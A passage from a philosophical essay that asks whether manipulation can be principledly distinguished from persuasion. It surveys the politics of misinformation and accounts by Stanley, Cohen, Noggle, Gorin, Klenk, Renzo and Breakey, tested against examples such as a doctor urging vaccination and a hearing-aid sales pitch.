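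Some of the same researchers also revived the Institute's approach. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, van der Linden, Lewandowsky and others tested short videos that taught viewers to recognise five techniques, including scapegoating, false dichotomies and emotionally manipulative language. Viewers became better at spotting the techniques. The videos don't say which party is right, so people of any politics can use them. But the doctor's story about the child who nearly died is emotional too, so viewers would still have to judge whether she was using the emotion to manipulate the father.

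### The label in Washington

Successive US administrations have used the word "misinformation" for opposite purposes. The Biden administration set up a Disinformation Governance Board in 2022, then shut it down under what Bauer describes as intense Republican opposition and a harassment campaign. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump said in a signed order that the previous government had infringed Americans' speech "under the guise" of fighting misinformation. That month Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the fact-checkers too politically biased.

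In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. It said it would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe free speech and advance "a preferred narrative". The State Department closed its office for countering "foreign information manipulation and interference" the same month, and in December it announced visa bans on five Europeans who had campaigned or legislated against harmful online content.

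Researchers who lost grants could accuse the government of suppressing inconvenient findings, while the government could say that it had stopped funding censorship. Either way, officials decided which label had official standing, as Foucault would have expected. But the change of president had no effect on how safe vaccines were.

Bauer draws a different lesson from the earlier history: scholars should openly defend the political values behind their work and recognise that their "visions and findings are particular, not universal". Openness about values is good advice and might have spared the Institute some embarrassment, but extending the point to findings is a mistake. Bauer reports that Beard wrote the remark about the telephone book in a letter, and whether that letter is in the archive doesn't depend on the politics of the person who looks for it.

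### From biased use to no fact of the matter

There can be facts about whether a term applies even when people use it with bias and somebody in authority chose the standard. Football supporters shout "offside" far more readily at the other team, and the committee that wrote the offside rule has changed it several times. Yet there is usually a fact about whether a striker was offside, and a camera can often show it. "Weed" is different, because gardeners apply it to whatever plants they don't want, and no botanist could identify weeds without asking them. The skeptic has to show that "manipulation" resembles "weed", and partisan use can't show that, since supporters misuse "offside" too.

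Unequal application doesn't even prove bias. The Institute defended its attention to reactionary propaganda by saying that such propaganda made up 90% of the total. That figure may have been a convenient guess, but someone could have checked it. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues checked something similar in a 2024 study of Twitter users. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later about four times as likely to be suspended as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the Trump supporters had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when groups of Republicans rated the sites' quality. A neutral rule against sharing low-quality news could therefore have produced unequal suspensions, though the study didn't establish what rule Twitter applied.

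The football comparison makes the line look easier to defend than it is, because rival supporters accept the same rulebook. If "misinformation" means whatever contradicts current official advice, its use depends on an authority, as the use of "heretic" does. Facebook began removing claims that the Covid virus was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May, though the evidence about the virus's origin was inconclusive on both dates.

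Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, looks for a definition that political opponents could share. His cases include callers who falsely tell minority voters that polling places have closed, a legislator who breaks up an alliance between two colleagues, and a committee that redraws electoral districts to weaken the opposition. He expects readers to disagree about which of these are wrong, but argues that all are manipulation. The phone calls are the hardest case for the skeptic. A voter may excuse them because they help her party, but she can't sensibly claim that her political allegiance determines whether the polling place is open. How well partisans separate such facts from their loyalties in practice is a question for experiments.

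### Stanley's account of propaganda

The philosopher Jason Stanley tries to keep "propaganda" as a critical term without making it a word for whatever one opposes. Prospect's review of his book *How Propaganda Works* (2015) quotes his definition, "the employment of a political ideal against itself". The kind of message that worries him most is presented as serving an ideal, such as liberty or equality, but tends to erode it. Such a message can be true. In Stanley's example, a politician in the United States says truthfully that there are Muslims among us, but in a way that presents them as a threat. The speaker can also be sincere. VoegelinView's *Propaganda and Democracy* quotes Stanley's aim of explaining how "sincere, well-meaning people" can produce propaganda without knowing it, because a flawed ideology has shaped what they believe.

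Stanley's definition improves on Bernays's test of whether the cause has merit, because a critic can judge speakers by the ideal they claim to serve. Critics can also use it against any party. Stanley is on the left, but a conservative could apply his definition to a university that punishes unpopular research in the name of free inquiry.

Applying Stanley's definition requires judging what a message tends to cause, which is partly a matter of evidence, and what the ideal requires. The second judgment raises much the same difficulty that the Institute had with "democracy". Supporters of the 2025 grant cuts could say that misinformation research used the ideal of an informed public to silence part of that public. Opponents could say that the government used the ideal of free speech to justify silencing researchers. Both accusations fit the definition. Evidence about who lost the chance to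 speak would help decide between them only if both sides agreed on whether withdrawing a grant or removing a post restricts speech.

Stanley's definition is therefore most useful to people who share an ideal but disagree about something else. Suppose a leaflet headed "Your child, your choice" leaves out how often the vaccine causes serious complications. The leaflet appeals to choice while undermining it, because it withholds information parents need to choose well. A parent who favours the vaccine could admit this as readily as one who opposes it. But if the two parents disagree about whether choice includes refusing a vaccine on a child's behalf, they can't use the definition to settle whether a leaflet defending that right is propaganda.

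## The argument that manipulation is too vague, too graded or too moral a concept to mark a boundary

Even outside politics, some philosophers doubt that the concept of manipulation can settle disputes about influence. They complain that it is too vague, too much a matter of degree, or too loaded with moral judgment to mark a boundary. The complaint runs together four claims:

1. Manipulation has borderline cases, in which nobody can say whether the word applies.
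2. Manipulation comes in degrees.
3. No set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation, meaning that no list of features fits every case of it and nothing else.
4. Calling something manipulation presupposes a judgment that something is wrong.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Something can come in degrees without having borderline cases. A line on paper can be more or less bent, but even the slightest bend means it isn't straight. People argue about whether chess is a sport, but hardly anyone thinks it is a sport to some precise degree. If murder means wrongful killing, its definition is short but still presupposes a moral judgment.

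A principled line between persuasion and manipulation has to sort clear cases correctly, rest on a describable difference, and be usable by people who disagree about the outcome. Borderline cases don't rule out such a line, and neither do differences of degree, because some scales have a natural break. Cooling water freezes at a particular temperature, but no particular height separates tall people from everyone else. The skeptic would have to show that manipulation is like height. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem because it makes the difference harder to describe. If the word "manipulation" presupposes a moral judgment, people with different morals may be unable to apply it in the same way.

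### Ackerman's combinatorial vagueness

In "The Concept of Manipulativeness" (1995), the philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued that manipulation shows "combinatorial vagueness", a term she took from William Alston. A word is vague in this way when several conditions bear on whether it applies and nobody can sharply separate the combinations that are enough from those that aren't. Baldness is vague in a simpler way, because it depends mainly on how much hair someone has and no exact amount marks the limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Ackerman's conditions for manipulation include deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, inhibiting rational deliberation and playing on non-rational impulses. She held that none of them is necessary or sufficient.

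The main evidence for this view is that counterexamples keep defeating proposed definitions. Cohen describes a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives willingly and in keeping with his values. The beggar hasn't lied or caused any mistake, but Cohen thinks he has manipulated the father. Some readers will say that the beggar only chose his moment well, so they won't accept the case as a counterexample. Cohen accepts that readers won't agree about all his examples, but he expects them to agree about the paradigm cases.

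He also compares two versions of a conversation about a party where David hopes to meet a friend of Dina's. In one version, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully mentions people who could help her career. In the other, he approaches her with the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen sees manipulation only in the second version, although David's reasons and his hidden motive are the same in both. He concludes that we could not have learned from any definition that such details matter, and that we need some feel for manipulation before we can apply a definition at all. The pair would be better evidence if it changed only one detail, because it doesn't show whether the verdict depends on who started the conversation or on Dina's feelings.

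If Ackerman is right, then, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, there can't be one moral reason that counts against every case of manipulation. But manipulation could still differ from persuasion. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so no single chemical formula fits all jade, but a geologist can tell either mineral from green glass. Similarly, "manipulation" might name two different things, trickery and pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry presents this as a possibility to accept only reluctantly, but it would help defenders of the line, who could draw one line between persuasion and trickery and another between persuasion and pressure.

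### Cohen's ten features and the machine

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which people apply based on several features, none of them necessary. He lists ten: the kind of intention the influencer has, the intensity of that intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and exerting influence where people expect little of it. Many philosophers have defined manipulation by just one of these, bypassing or subverting reason. For Cohen, the more of the features a case has, the closer it comes to the prototype.

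Cohen unites the cluster with a metaphor. To see an act as manipulation, he thinks, is to see one person operating another like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The metaphor fits the history of the word, which comes from the Latin for "hand" and still describes what workers do with heavy machinery. On this view, a manipulator has to know what moves the other person and use it to operate him from within. Cohen therefore doesn't count the grumpy man's lie about the way to the market as manipulation, since it would work on anyone who understands English.

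A sales pitch shows how the features can build up. Ruth, a widow in her seventies, asks about hearing aids in a shop. Tom, the salesman, recommends one that costs $2,000. He tells her truthfully that it did best in tests of conversation in noisy rooms, that a cheaper one might be enough, and that he earns more commission on the expensive one. Almost nobody would call this manipulation.

Now suppose that Tom changes one thing at a time and keeps each change, without ever telling Ruth anything false. He stops mentioning the commission. He rings her doorbell instead of waiting for her to visit the shop. Before he rings, he learns from a neighbour that she is afraid of losing touch with her grandchildren, and he builds the pitch around hearing their voices. He plans a series of small agreements, starting with a free hearing test and a week's trial. He tells her that the price goes up tomorrow,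 which is true, so that she won't wait to talk to her daughter. Finally, he recommends the expensive model, knowing that the cheaper one would suit her better because she rarely goes anywhere noisy.

Each change adds or strengthens a feature on Cohen's list. Tom becomes less transparent about what he stands to gain, then tries to influence Ruth at home, where she doesn't expect it. The neighbour's information gives him insight into her thinking and a vulnerability to exploit. The planned agreements make her a pawn in his scheme, the deadline weakens her control over the decision, and the last change leaves her worse off.

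Most people would probably call the final pitch manipulation, but they would disagree about when the manipulation started. On Cohen's account, the parameters change gradually until they reach a threshold at which people begin to see the influence as manipulation. The change that crosses the threshold need not be important in itself. Moving the pitch to Ruth's home seems minor because it comes early in the series, but it might have seemed decisive if Tom had first made all the other changes in the shop.

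The features in the list are easier to agree on than the threshold. Ruth's daughter may be delighted with the purchase and her son furious, but both can establish that Tom questioned the neighbour and kept quiet about his commission. They may still disagree about whether he manipulated their mother, and the machine metaphor is little help in settling that. Gorgias compared speech to drugs, so he could have seen even the honest pitch as a mechanism at work. Cohen can answer that most people don't see it that way, but then his theory depends on how far people's perceptions agree, which surveys and experiments would have to test.

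### Does the word already contain the verdict?

Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence because he thinks moral argument should start from objective facts that give people reason to condemn or approve of something. Words like "manipulation", in his view, should pick out such facts. Jongepier and Klenk report his example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security. People might well applaud the politician. Wood (2009) argues similarly in *Exploitation* that exploitation is not unjust by definition, so a fundamentally just society could still be full of it.

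The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a more dramatic case, in which Irving, an interrogator, manipulates Tonya, a terrorist, into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would say both that he manipulated her and that he was right to do so. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, they would be contradicting themselves, but it is much more likely that the definition is mistaken.

Psychologists also use the word neutrally. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that David Buss and his colleagues treat "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". Their usage shows that the word doesn't have to imply condemnation, but it does little to help separate manipulation from persuasion, because it covers rational persuasion too. Giving reasons was one of the six tactics of manipulation that Buss's group listed in 1987.

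Guilt is a harder case for Wood's side. Cohen quotes Noggle as saying that it does not seem manipulative to make someone feel guilty about something "clearly immoral". Suppose Tonya plans to empty her mother's savings account, and Irving says, "Think what this will do to your mother." That sounds like a moral argument. Now suppose she plans to take a job abroad, and he says the same thing in the same tone. Many people would call that a guilt trip. The main difference between the cases is that only the first plan is wrong.

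Guilt is a response to wrongdoing, so nobody can tell whether Tonya's guilt is appropriate without deciding whether her plan is wrong. That judgment is about her plan and not about Irving's way of influencing her, so it doesn't make manipulation wrong by definition. But the case does show that people who disagree about morals may be unable to apply the concept in the same way. Relatives who believe that a daughter must live near her parents will think Irving gave Tonya a fair reminder about the job, while her friends will think he manipulated her, even if both groups agree about everything he said and why he said it.

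Defenders can answer part of this. Cohen argues that people can use guilt manipulatively even over a real wrong, for example by rubbing it in. The relatives and the friends could both object if Irving raised the subject at dinner every night for a month. If he sees nothing wrong with the job and only wants Tonya to stay and share the rent, both groups can also recognise that he is using guilt he considers undeserved, without agreeing about what daughters owe their parents. But if Irving is sincere and says it only once, they will remain divided.

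Judgments about what is good for people can cause the same problem. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many ordinary sales practices as manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Sarah Skwire's objection that they inferred manipulation mainly from customers' choices they considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not she is fair to them, it is a mistake to infer manipulation from a bad purchase, because people also make bad purchases without being manipulated. The case against Tom is stronger because most of it rests on what he did and would stand even if Ruth had chosen well.

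Philosophers have had a similar argument about coercion. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts "moralized" if they hold that coercion requires prior normative judgments, and "non-moralized" if they deny it. A robber and a shopkeeper who refuses to hand over goods until the customer pays both make threats, but on a moralized account the shopkeeper's threat isn't coercive because the goods are his. Few people conclude from this reliance on moral judgment that there is no difference between the two. A skeptic who rejects the line around manipulation because it depends on moral judgments, but accepts one around coercion, should therefore explain why she treats them differently.

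### Manipulation that is not bad

Cohen looks for a purely descriptive concept, as Wood recommends, and argues that manipulation is not even typically bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he thinks it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are bad. For him, manipulation includes calming a person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social encounter goes smoothly, which hardly anyone would object to.

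Cohen also gives a more formal argument in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He concludes that manipulation is not wrong in itself, even to a degree that other considerations could outweigh, because no wrong-making feature such as deception or exploitation is present in every case. That doesn't follow without a further premise. Every crime breaks some law, although no single law covers all crimes, and every manipulation might likewise be wrong for some reason. The example of the nervous guest supports his conclusion better, since it is hard to find anything wrong with calming her.

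If Cohen is right, calling something manipulation doesn't presuppose that it is wrong, which answers the fourth complaint. But if calming a guest and Tom's final pitch both count as manipulation, showing that something is manipulation does little to settle whether to object to it. People who wanted a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence have to draw it within manipulation, which may require the same moral judgments that Cohen kept out of the definition.

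### Clear cases, comparisons and legal limits

The usual reply to complaints about vagueness is that vague concepts still have clear cases. Moral limits are often vague. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) gives the example of saving a friend at the expense of strangers, which is permissible if the strangers are few and impermissible if they are very many, though no particular number seems to mark the limit. It doesn't follow that any number is acceptable. Similarly, even if Tom began to manipulate Ruth at no exact point, that doesn't show that his honest pitch was manipulation or that his final one wasn't.

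This reply defeats the argument from borderline cases. It works less well against the argument from combinations of features, because the features of manipulation, unlike strangers, can't be added up in any obvious way. Defenders often say that degrees can still be compared, and sometimes they can. Tom's final pitch is more manipulative than his first because it has everything troubling that the first had and much more. But it's unclear whether a month of open nagging is more or less manipulative than one subtle, well-hidden appeal to vanity. People who care more about pressure may rank the two differently from people who care more about secrecy, and neither ranking need be mistaken.

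Forms of influence may not fall on a tidy scale even if we rank them by a single feature. Some philosophers rank rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion by increasing pressure. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a frivolous rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist, but people normally call the threat coercion and the offer manipulation, so the amount of pressure can't explain the difference.

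Another reply is that the law regularly sets limits on things that vary continuously. Nearly every American state sets the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%. Legislators could have chosen 0.07%, since nothing special happens to a driver at 0.08%, but the limit is useful because alcohol impairs driving and a machine can measure how much is in a driver's blood. No machine measures manipulation, so a closer comparison is with the rules on undue influence, which let people escape agreements that someone pushed them into.

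Police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, questioned him and released him on bail. By his account, he had gone forty hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment and told him to resign immediately or face dismissal and publicity. He resigned, a court later dismissed the charges, and he sued to get his job back. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeals court let the case proceed. It listed seven signs of excessive persuasion, including an unusual time or place, insistence on finishing at once, several persuaders working on one person, and claims that there is no time to consult an adviser. It said persuasion may be excessive when a number of these signs occur together.

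The court was in effect using a cluster concept. Someone who thought Odorizzi should lose his job could still see that two officials had come to the home of an exhausted man and demanded an immediate answer. But the list doesn't specify how many signs are enough, so two careful judges could reach different verdicts on the same facts. The law's success with such concepts therefore shows that a boundary can be workable without marking a difference in kind.

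Together these replies support a useful but incomplete scale from persuasion to manipulation. It has clear cases at both ends and allows many comparisons that people with different loyalties can make, but some pairs of cases have no agreed order, and someone has to choose where to put any cut-off. Skeptics usually concede less than this, while most defenders want more because they think persuasion and manipulation differ in kind, not only in degree.

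The failure of definitions so far doesn't rule out a difference in kind. Doctors used to recognise consumption by a cluster of signs such as coughing, fever and weight loss, none of which every patient had. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes it, which gave the cluster a single explanation. Noggle thinks manipulation also has a single explanation, in the mistakes that manipulators try to induce, while Cohen thinks there is nothing more to it than people's perception of the features on his list. De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* announced two special issues on manipulation, one in which Noggle and Cohen answer each other and another in which four more authors comment. To restore a difference in kind, Noggle or someone else would have to find a feature that explains why the others on Cohen's list matter when they do.

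## Accounts that defend a principled line

Several philosophers have proposed a feature that separates manipulation from persuasion. Some say that manipulation is hidden, and others that it leads people into mistakes or interferes with their response to reasons. Still others say that manipulators don't care whether they show people any reasons. Defenders of each view have to answer the ubiquity argument that all persuasion works partly by non-rational means. They also have to account for difficult cases, such as open nagging and sound arguments offered for a terrible purpose.

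### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about digital technology, proposed that "manipulation is hidden influence". As Klenk quotes them, influence is hidden when people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. They regard persuasion and coercion as open by comparison. Someone who hears an argument or a threat knows roughly what the speaker is doing, but a shopper who lingers because of slow background music usually doesn't notice the music's effect.

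The account explains why manipulation seems hostile to reason, since people can't scrutinise an influence they haven't noticed. People on opposite sides of a dispute could also agree on how to apply it, because whether the father noticed the doctor's choice of wording doesn't depend on whether vaccines are safe.

But much of what people call manipulation is obvious to its victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions a teenager who nags for a new phone. Klenk discusses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a guilt trip, in which Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother "will be sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Janice can see what he wants and how he is trying to get it. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence. That is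 true of Iago, but the teenager isn't hiding anything.

Klenk also objects that, on this account, a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the customer sees through the appeal. Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the salesman does, not on how alert the customer is. This is a weaker objection to the account than the open cases are. A liar hasn't deceived a listener who disbelieves him, but we can still say that he tried.

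Hiddenness couldn't be enough for manipulation either. If it were, the ubiquity argument would apply fully, because the father probably doesn't notice most of the effects of the doctor's tone.

### Leading people into mistakes

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that manipulators try to lead people astray. He describes beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting, and says that to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from that setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the decision at hand. Desires should match what a person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

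In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jill is anxious that her employer may lay people off. Jack brings up the layoffs to bully her into agreeing while she is worried. He tells her nothing false or new. Noggle counts this as manipulation because Jack is using her anxiety to make something irrelevant prominent in her decision.

Defenders also use this theory as their main reply to the ubiquity argument. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail, so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. The description works on the listener's emotions, as Jack's reminder does, but the speaker is trying to move the listener toward the right response. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and doesn't think it is manipulative. On this theory, the difference depends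 on whether the persuader is trying to improve or degrade the other person's grasp of the situation, and the same tone of voice can serve either purpose.

Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes two doctors who use the same framing effect. Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to give an expensive treatment to Ms Jackson, who is ninety and wants it badly. To avoid upsetting her, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she decides that it is too risky. He exploits the wording to get a decision that goes against what she values. The other doctor uses the effect to offset a distortion caused by a patient's severe depression, which helps her make the decision that fits her own considered judgment. Both influences are non-rational, so non-rationality alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

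Gorin himself calls both doctors manipulators, though he doesn't think the depressed patient's doctor does anything wrong. Whether he or Noggle is right, we can describe a difference between the doctors that the ubiquity argument ruled out.

Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks well-meant manipulation, in which the manipulator believes that the resulting behaviour is right. The objection isn't quite fair, because Noggle's ideals apply to beliefs, desires and emotions as well as behaviour. If the doctor told the father that half of all unvaccinated children die, she would be trying to give him a false belief, and so manipulating him, even if vaccinating his daughter is the right thing to do. In a footnote, Noggle explicitly allows for manipulation meant to leave its victim better off in the end.

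Nagging is harder to explain as a way of causing mistakes, because a parent nagged into buying a teenager a phone doesn't seem to believe or feel anything inappropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Noggle answered in 2025 that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, or weakness of will. The parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it to get a quiet evening. Knowingly choosing the worse option is a mistake, much as holding a false belief is, so trickery and pressure would both succeed by getting people to make mistakes.

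Cohen replies that giving in to pressure is often sensible. He borrows another of Barnhill's cases, in which a couple are discussing a camping trip and the partner who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation, yet the parent who gives in hasn't made a mistake.

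In 1996 Noggle set aside influence that works by changing people's circumstances, which he compared to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. He could set aside the cheering children for the same reason. But nagging also changes the parent's circumstances, by making refusal unpleasant. If the teenager keeps nagging until buying the phone really is the best option left, the parent who gives in makes no mistake, so on his account the nagging stops being manipulation when it becomes unbearable. This odd result suggests that pressure doesn't always work through mistakes.

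### Sound arguments with bad motives

Manipulators can also use good arguments. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may serve as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will also use good reasons whenever they work better.

In one of Gorin's examples, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James tells no lies and doesn't interfere with Jacques's thinking, but it is hard to disagree with Gorin that James manipulated him.

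The hidden-influence account doesn't easily explain why James is manipulating Jacques, since James makes his arguments openly and conceals only his motive. Noggle can explain it if James considers the suicide a mistake, because James then exploits a belief about the meaning of life that he thinks is false. But if James sincerely agrees that a life without God isn't worth living, he believes he is leading Jacques to the truth, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating him, even though money is his only motive.

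Gorin later offered a definition that covers James whatever he believes. As Cohen quotes it, one person (A) manipulates another (B) by deliberately getting B to do something, without coercion, when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. A believes that B doesn't have sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B does have sufficient reason, but that reason isn't what motivates A.
3. B's reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act in light of a different one.
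4. A uses a means of influence, such as framing or background music, that doesn't reliably track reasons.

If James thinks Jacques has no good reason to die, he meets the first condition. If he thinks Jacques has one, he meets the second, because he is acting for the money.

The drawback is that Gorin's definition also covers a lot of ordinary advice. Cohen tests it on two conversations at a party, in which David gives Dina truthful advice while hoping to meet her friend. Cohen sees manipulation only in the one where David approaches Dina, knowing that she is attracted to him. He objects that the definition doesn't show which condition to apply to which conversation.

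Gorin's definition requires only one of its conditions to be met. David's ulterior motive meets one in both conversations, so Gorin has to call both manipulation. This seems wrong for the conversation in which Dina asked. By the same reasoning, a plumber who truthfully says that a boiler needs replacing would be manipulating the customer if she said it mainly because she wanted the work.

The condition about means that don't track reasons is also too broad. Cohen observes that it covers a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder. A defender who relies on this condition has no answer to the ubiquity argument.

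### Carelessness and interference

Gorin's definition misses a difference between David and James. David is too honest to give Dina anything but good reasons, whereas James would presumably have used bad arguments if they had worked better. Klenk's account depends on this difference. He defines manipulation as careless influence: the manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it will reveal any reasons that person has for doing so. We can test whether an influencer was careless by asking whether he would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

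James almost certainly would have. David probably wouldn't, unless he was also counting on Dina's attraction to him. The nagging teenager counts as a manipulator too, even though the nagging is open, because it doesn't show parents why they should buy a phone.

Mike's guilt trip is a less clear case than Klenk suggests. Mike's fear may be a reason for Janice to stay at home. The first time he mentions it, he may be telling her something she ought to consider, but by Sunday evening he isn't telling her anything new.

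Klenk's account also handles a case that Cohen uses against Gorin. A couple on a bad date fill the silence by explaining abstract ideas to each other, and both come away with a few badly supported beliefs. They are careless about their arguments, but they aren't trying to convince each other, so Klenk doesn't have to call it manipulation.

Klenk accepts that his definition covers a great deal, because he doesn't regard manipulation as bad in itself. On his view, many parents manipulate small children, and many sellers manipulate buyers, because they choose whatever is most likely to work. His boundary is fairly clear, and it may suit machines better than most because it doesn't require a wish to mislead. But it counts a lot of harmless influence as manipulation, along with Iago's. A skeptic could accept it and still deny that there is a line near where most people draw one.

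In 2025, the philosopher Massimo Renzo proposed a narrower account, which requires interference and not just carelessness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes him, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, in order to make them fall short, either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's reason rather than bypass it. Iago, for example, relies on Othello to draw conclusions from a misplaced handkerchief.

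The point about wrong reasons helps account for nagging. There may have been a good reason to buy the phone, such as the teenager's safety, but a parent who buys it to get a quiet evening isn't responding to that reason. The point also covers a doctor who flatters a patient into taking a drug the patient needs.

The main doubt the Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises about such accounts is that there are several kinds of reason, and it isn't clear which of them manipulators interfere with. Janice may have a moral reason to spare her parents the worry and a prudential reason to take the holiday she has booked. If the moral reason is stronger, Mike may be helping her respond to it; otherwise, he is hindering her.

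### Leaving out part of the truth

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a kind of influence that most of these accounts miss. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, wants to convince Bob of her position on abortion. She keeps some facts about fetal development to herself because Bob would probably count them against her position, and she thinks he would be wrong to. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

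Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a thesis. She believes the thesis is true and justified. She knows of accurate evidence that he might consider important counterevidence, and she deliberately leaves it out in case it misleads him. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this. The last condition excludes many familiar cases, since jurors know that lawyers present one side and customers know that salespeople are there to sell. Breakey also excuses people who leave something out because time is short or the listener already knows it.

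By Noggle's standard, Anna isn't manipulating Bob, since she is steering him away from what she considers a mistake. She isn't careless in Klenk's sense either, because she wants Bob to see the reasons that convinced her. Breakey thinks she still wrongs him, because she decides for him which facts he should weigh, and her method would stop working if she told him about it.

A persuader may sincerely try to improve someone's grasp of a situation while giving them no say in what would improve it. This is a problem for the reply to the ubiquity argument. The reply still shows that non-rational influence can be harmless, but it doesn't show that good intentions are enough to rule out manipulation.

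Doctors are a hard case for Breakey. A patient may expect his doctor, as a medical expert, to keep to medical science, but he may also expect her to mention anything he would want to know before consenting.

### The doctor and the father

Suppose the father doesn't notice that the doctor chose the survival wording, and she believes the vaccine is right for his daughter. She might have chosen that wording to calm a fear she thinks is exaggerated, or only because more parents agree when they hear it. Suppose she also knows of a true report of a child who had a seizure the day after the vaccine. She thinks the seizure was a coincidence and leaves the report out so as not to mislead him. The table shows whether she is manipulating him according to each account.

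| What makes influence manipulative | Wording chosen to calm an exaggerated fear | Wording chosen only because it works | Seizure report left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The influencer is trying to cause what she considers a mistake | No | No | No |
| It meets one of Gorin's four conditions | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The influencer intentionally interferes with the response to reasons | No | Unclear | Probably not |
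| The influencer is careless about revealing reasons | No | Yes | No |
| The influencer withholds evidence the listener would want | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, unless he should expect it |

Noggle and Klenk's most telling disagreement is about the doctor who chooses the wording only because it works. By Noggle's standard she isn't manipulating the father, because she isn't trying to mislead him. For Klenk, her indifference makes her a manipulator. Most people who overheard her explaining her method to a colleague would probably lean towards Klenk's answer.

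The true story about the child who nearly died is an easier case. If she tells it openly, to make the father take seriously a danger she thinks he underrates, it is not clearly manipulation under any of the accounts.

The table would look the same for the practitioner who opposes vaccines, if he is as sincere as the doctor and has similar motives. Anyone who calls him a manipulator but not her has to appeal to the fact that he is wrong about vaccines.

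### Whose standard counts

The skeptic's best rejoinder is that even if manipulating people means trying to give them false beliefs, inappropriate emotions or bad reasons, people dispute which beliefs are false, which emotions are inappropriate and which reasons are bad. Noggle concedes much of this. He admits that there is no procedure for deciding which facts are relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance.

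Cohen supports this point with the example of interview clothes. They may impress an interviewer more than they should, but even Noggle hesitates to call them manipulative. Cohen infers that influence becomes manipulative when it breaks the prevailing norms, not when it falls short of an ideal. If he is right, the defenders have only separated the influence a community accepts from the influence it doesn't, which is much what the political critic claims.

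Some defenders, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which a false belief is a mistake whether or not anyone recognises it. This answers the skeptic in theory, but it would leave the doctor and the practitioner accusing each other of manipulation. It also implies that someone could manipulate a listener while telling him only what she believes is true and relevant, which Noggle finds hard to accept.

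Another option is to use the listener's own standard. Breakey's account partly does this, because it depends on what Bob, the listener, would consider relevant, and people on both sides of the abortion debate could agree about that. But some listeners consider almost anything relevant. Breakey responds that people should expect a scientist not to bring up pseudoscience, so the listener's own standard doesn't always decide the matter.

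Noggle chose the influencer's standard by analogy with lying. A person lies by asserting what she believes to be false, even if it is true. Likewise, she manipulates someone by trying to move him away from what she considers the ideal, even if she is wrong about it. Noggle adds that forbidding manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are manipulating someone.

This account is the strongest answer to the skeptic because it separates whether someone is manipulating people from who is right. The doctor and the practitioner could agree that a colleague who frightens parents more than he thinks the danger warrants is manipulating them. The account resembles Aristotle's test of the speaker's purpose, but it also covers attempts to influence desires and emotions without argument.

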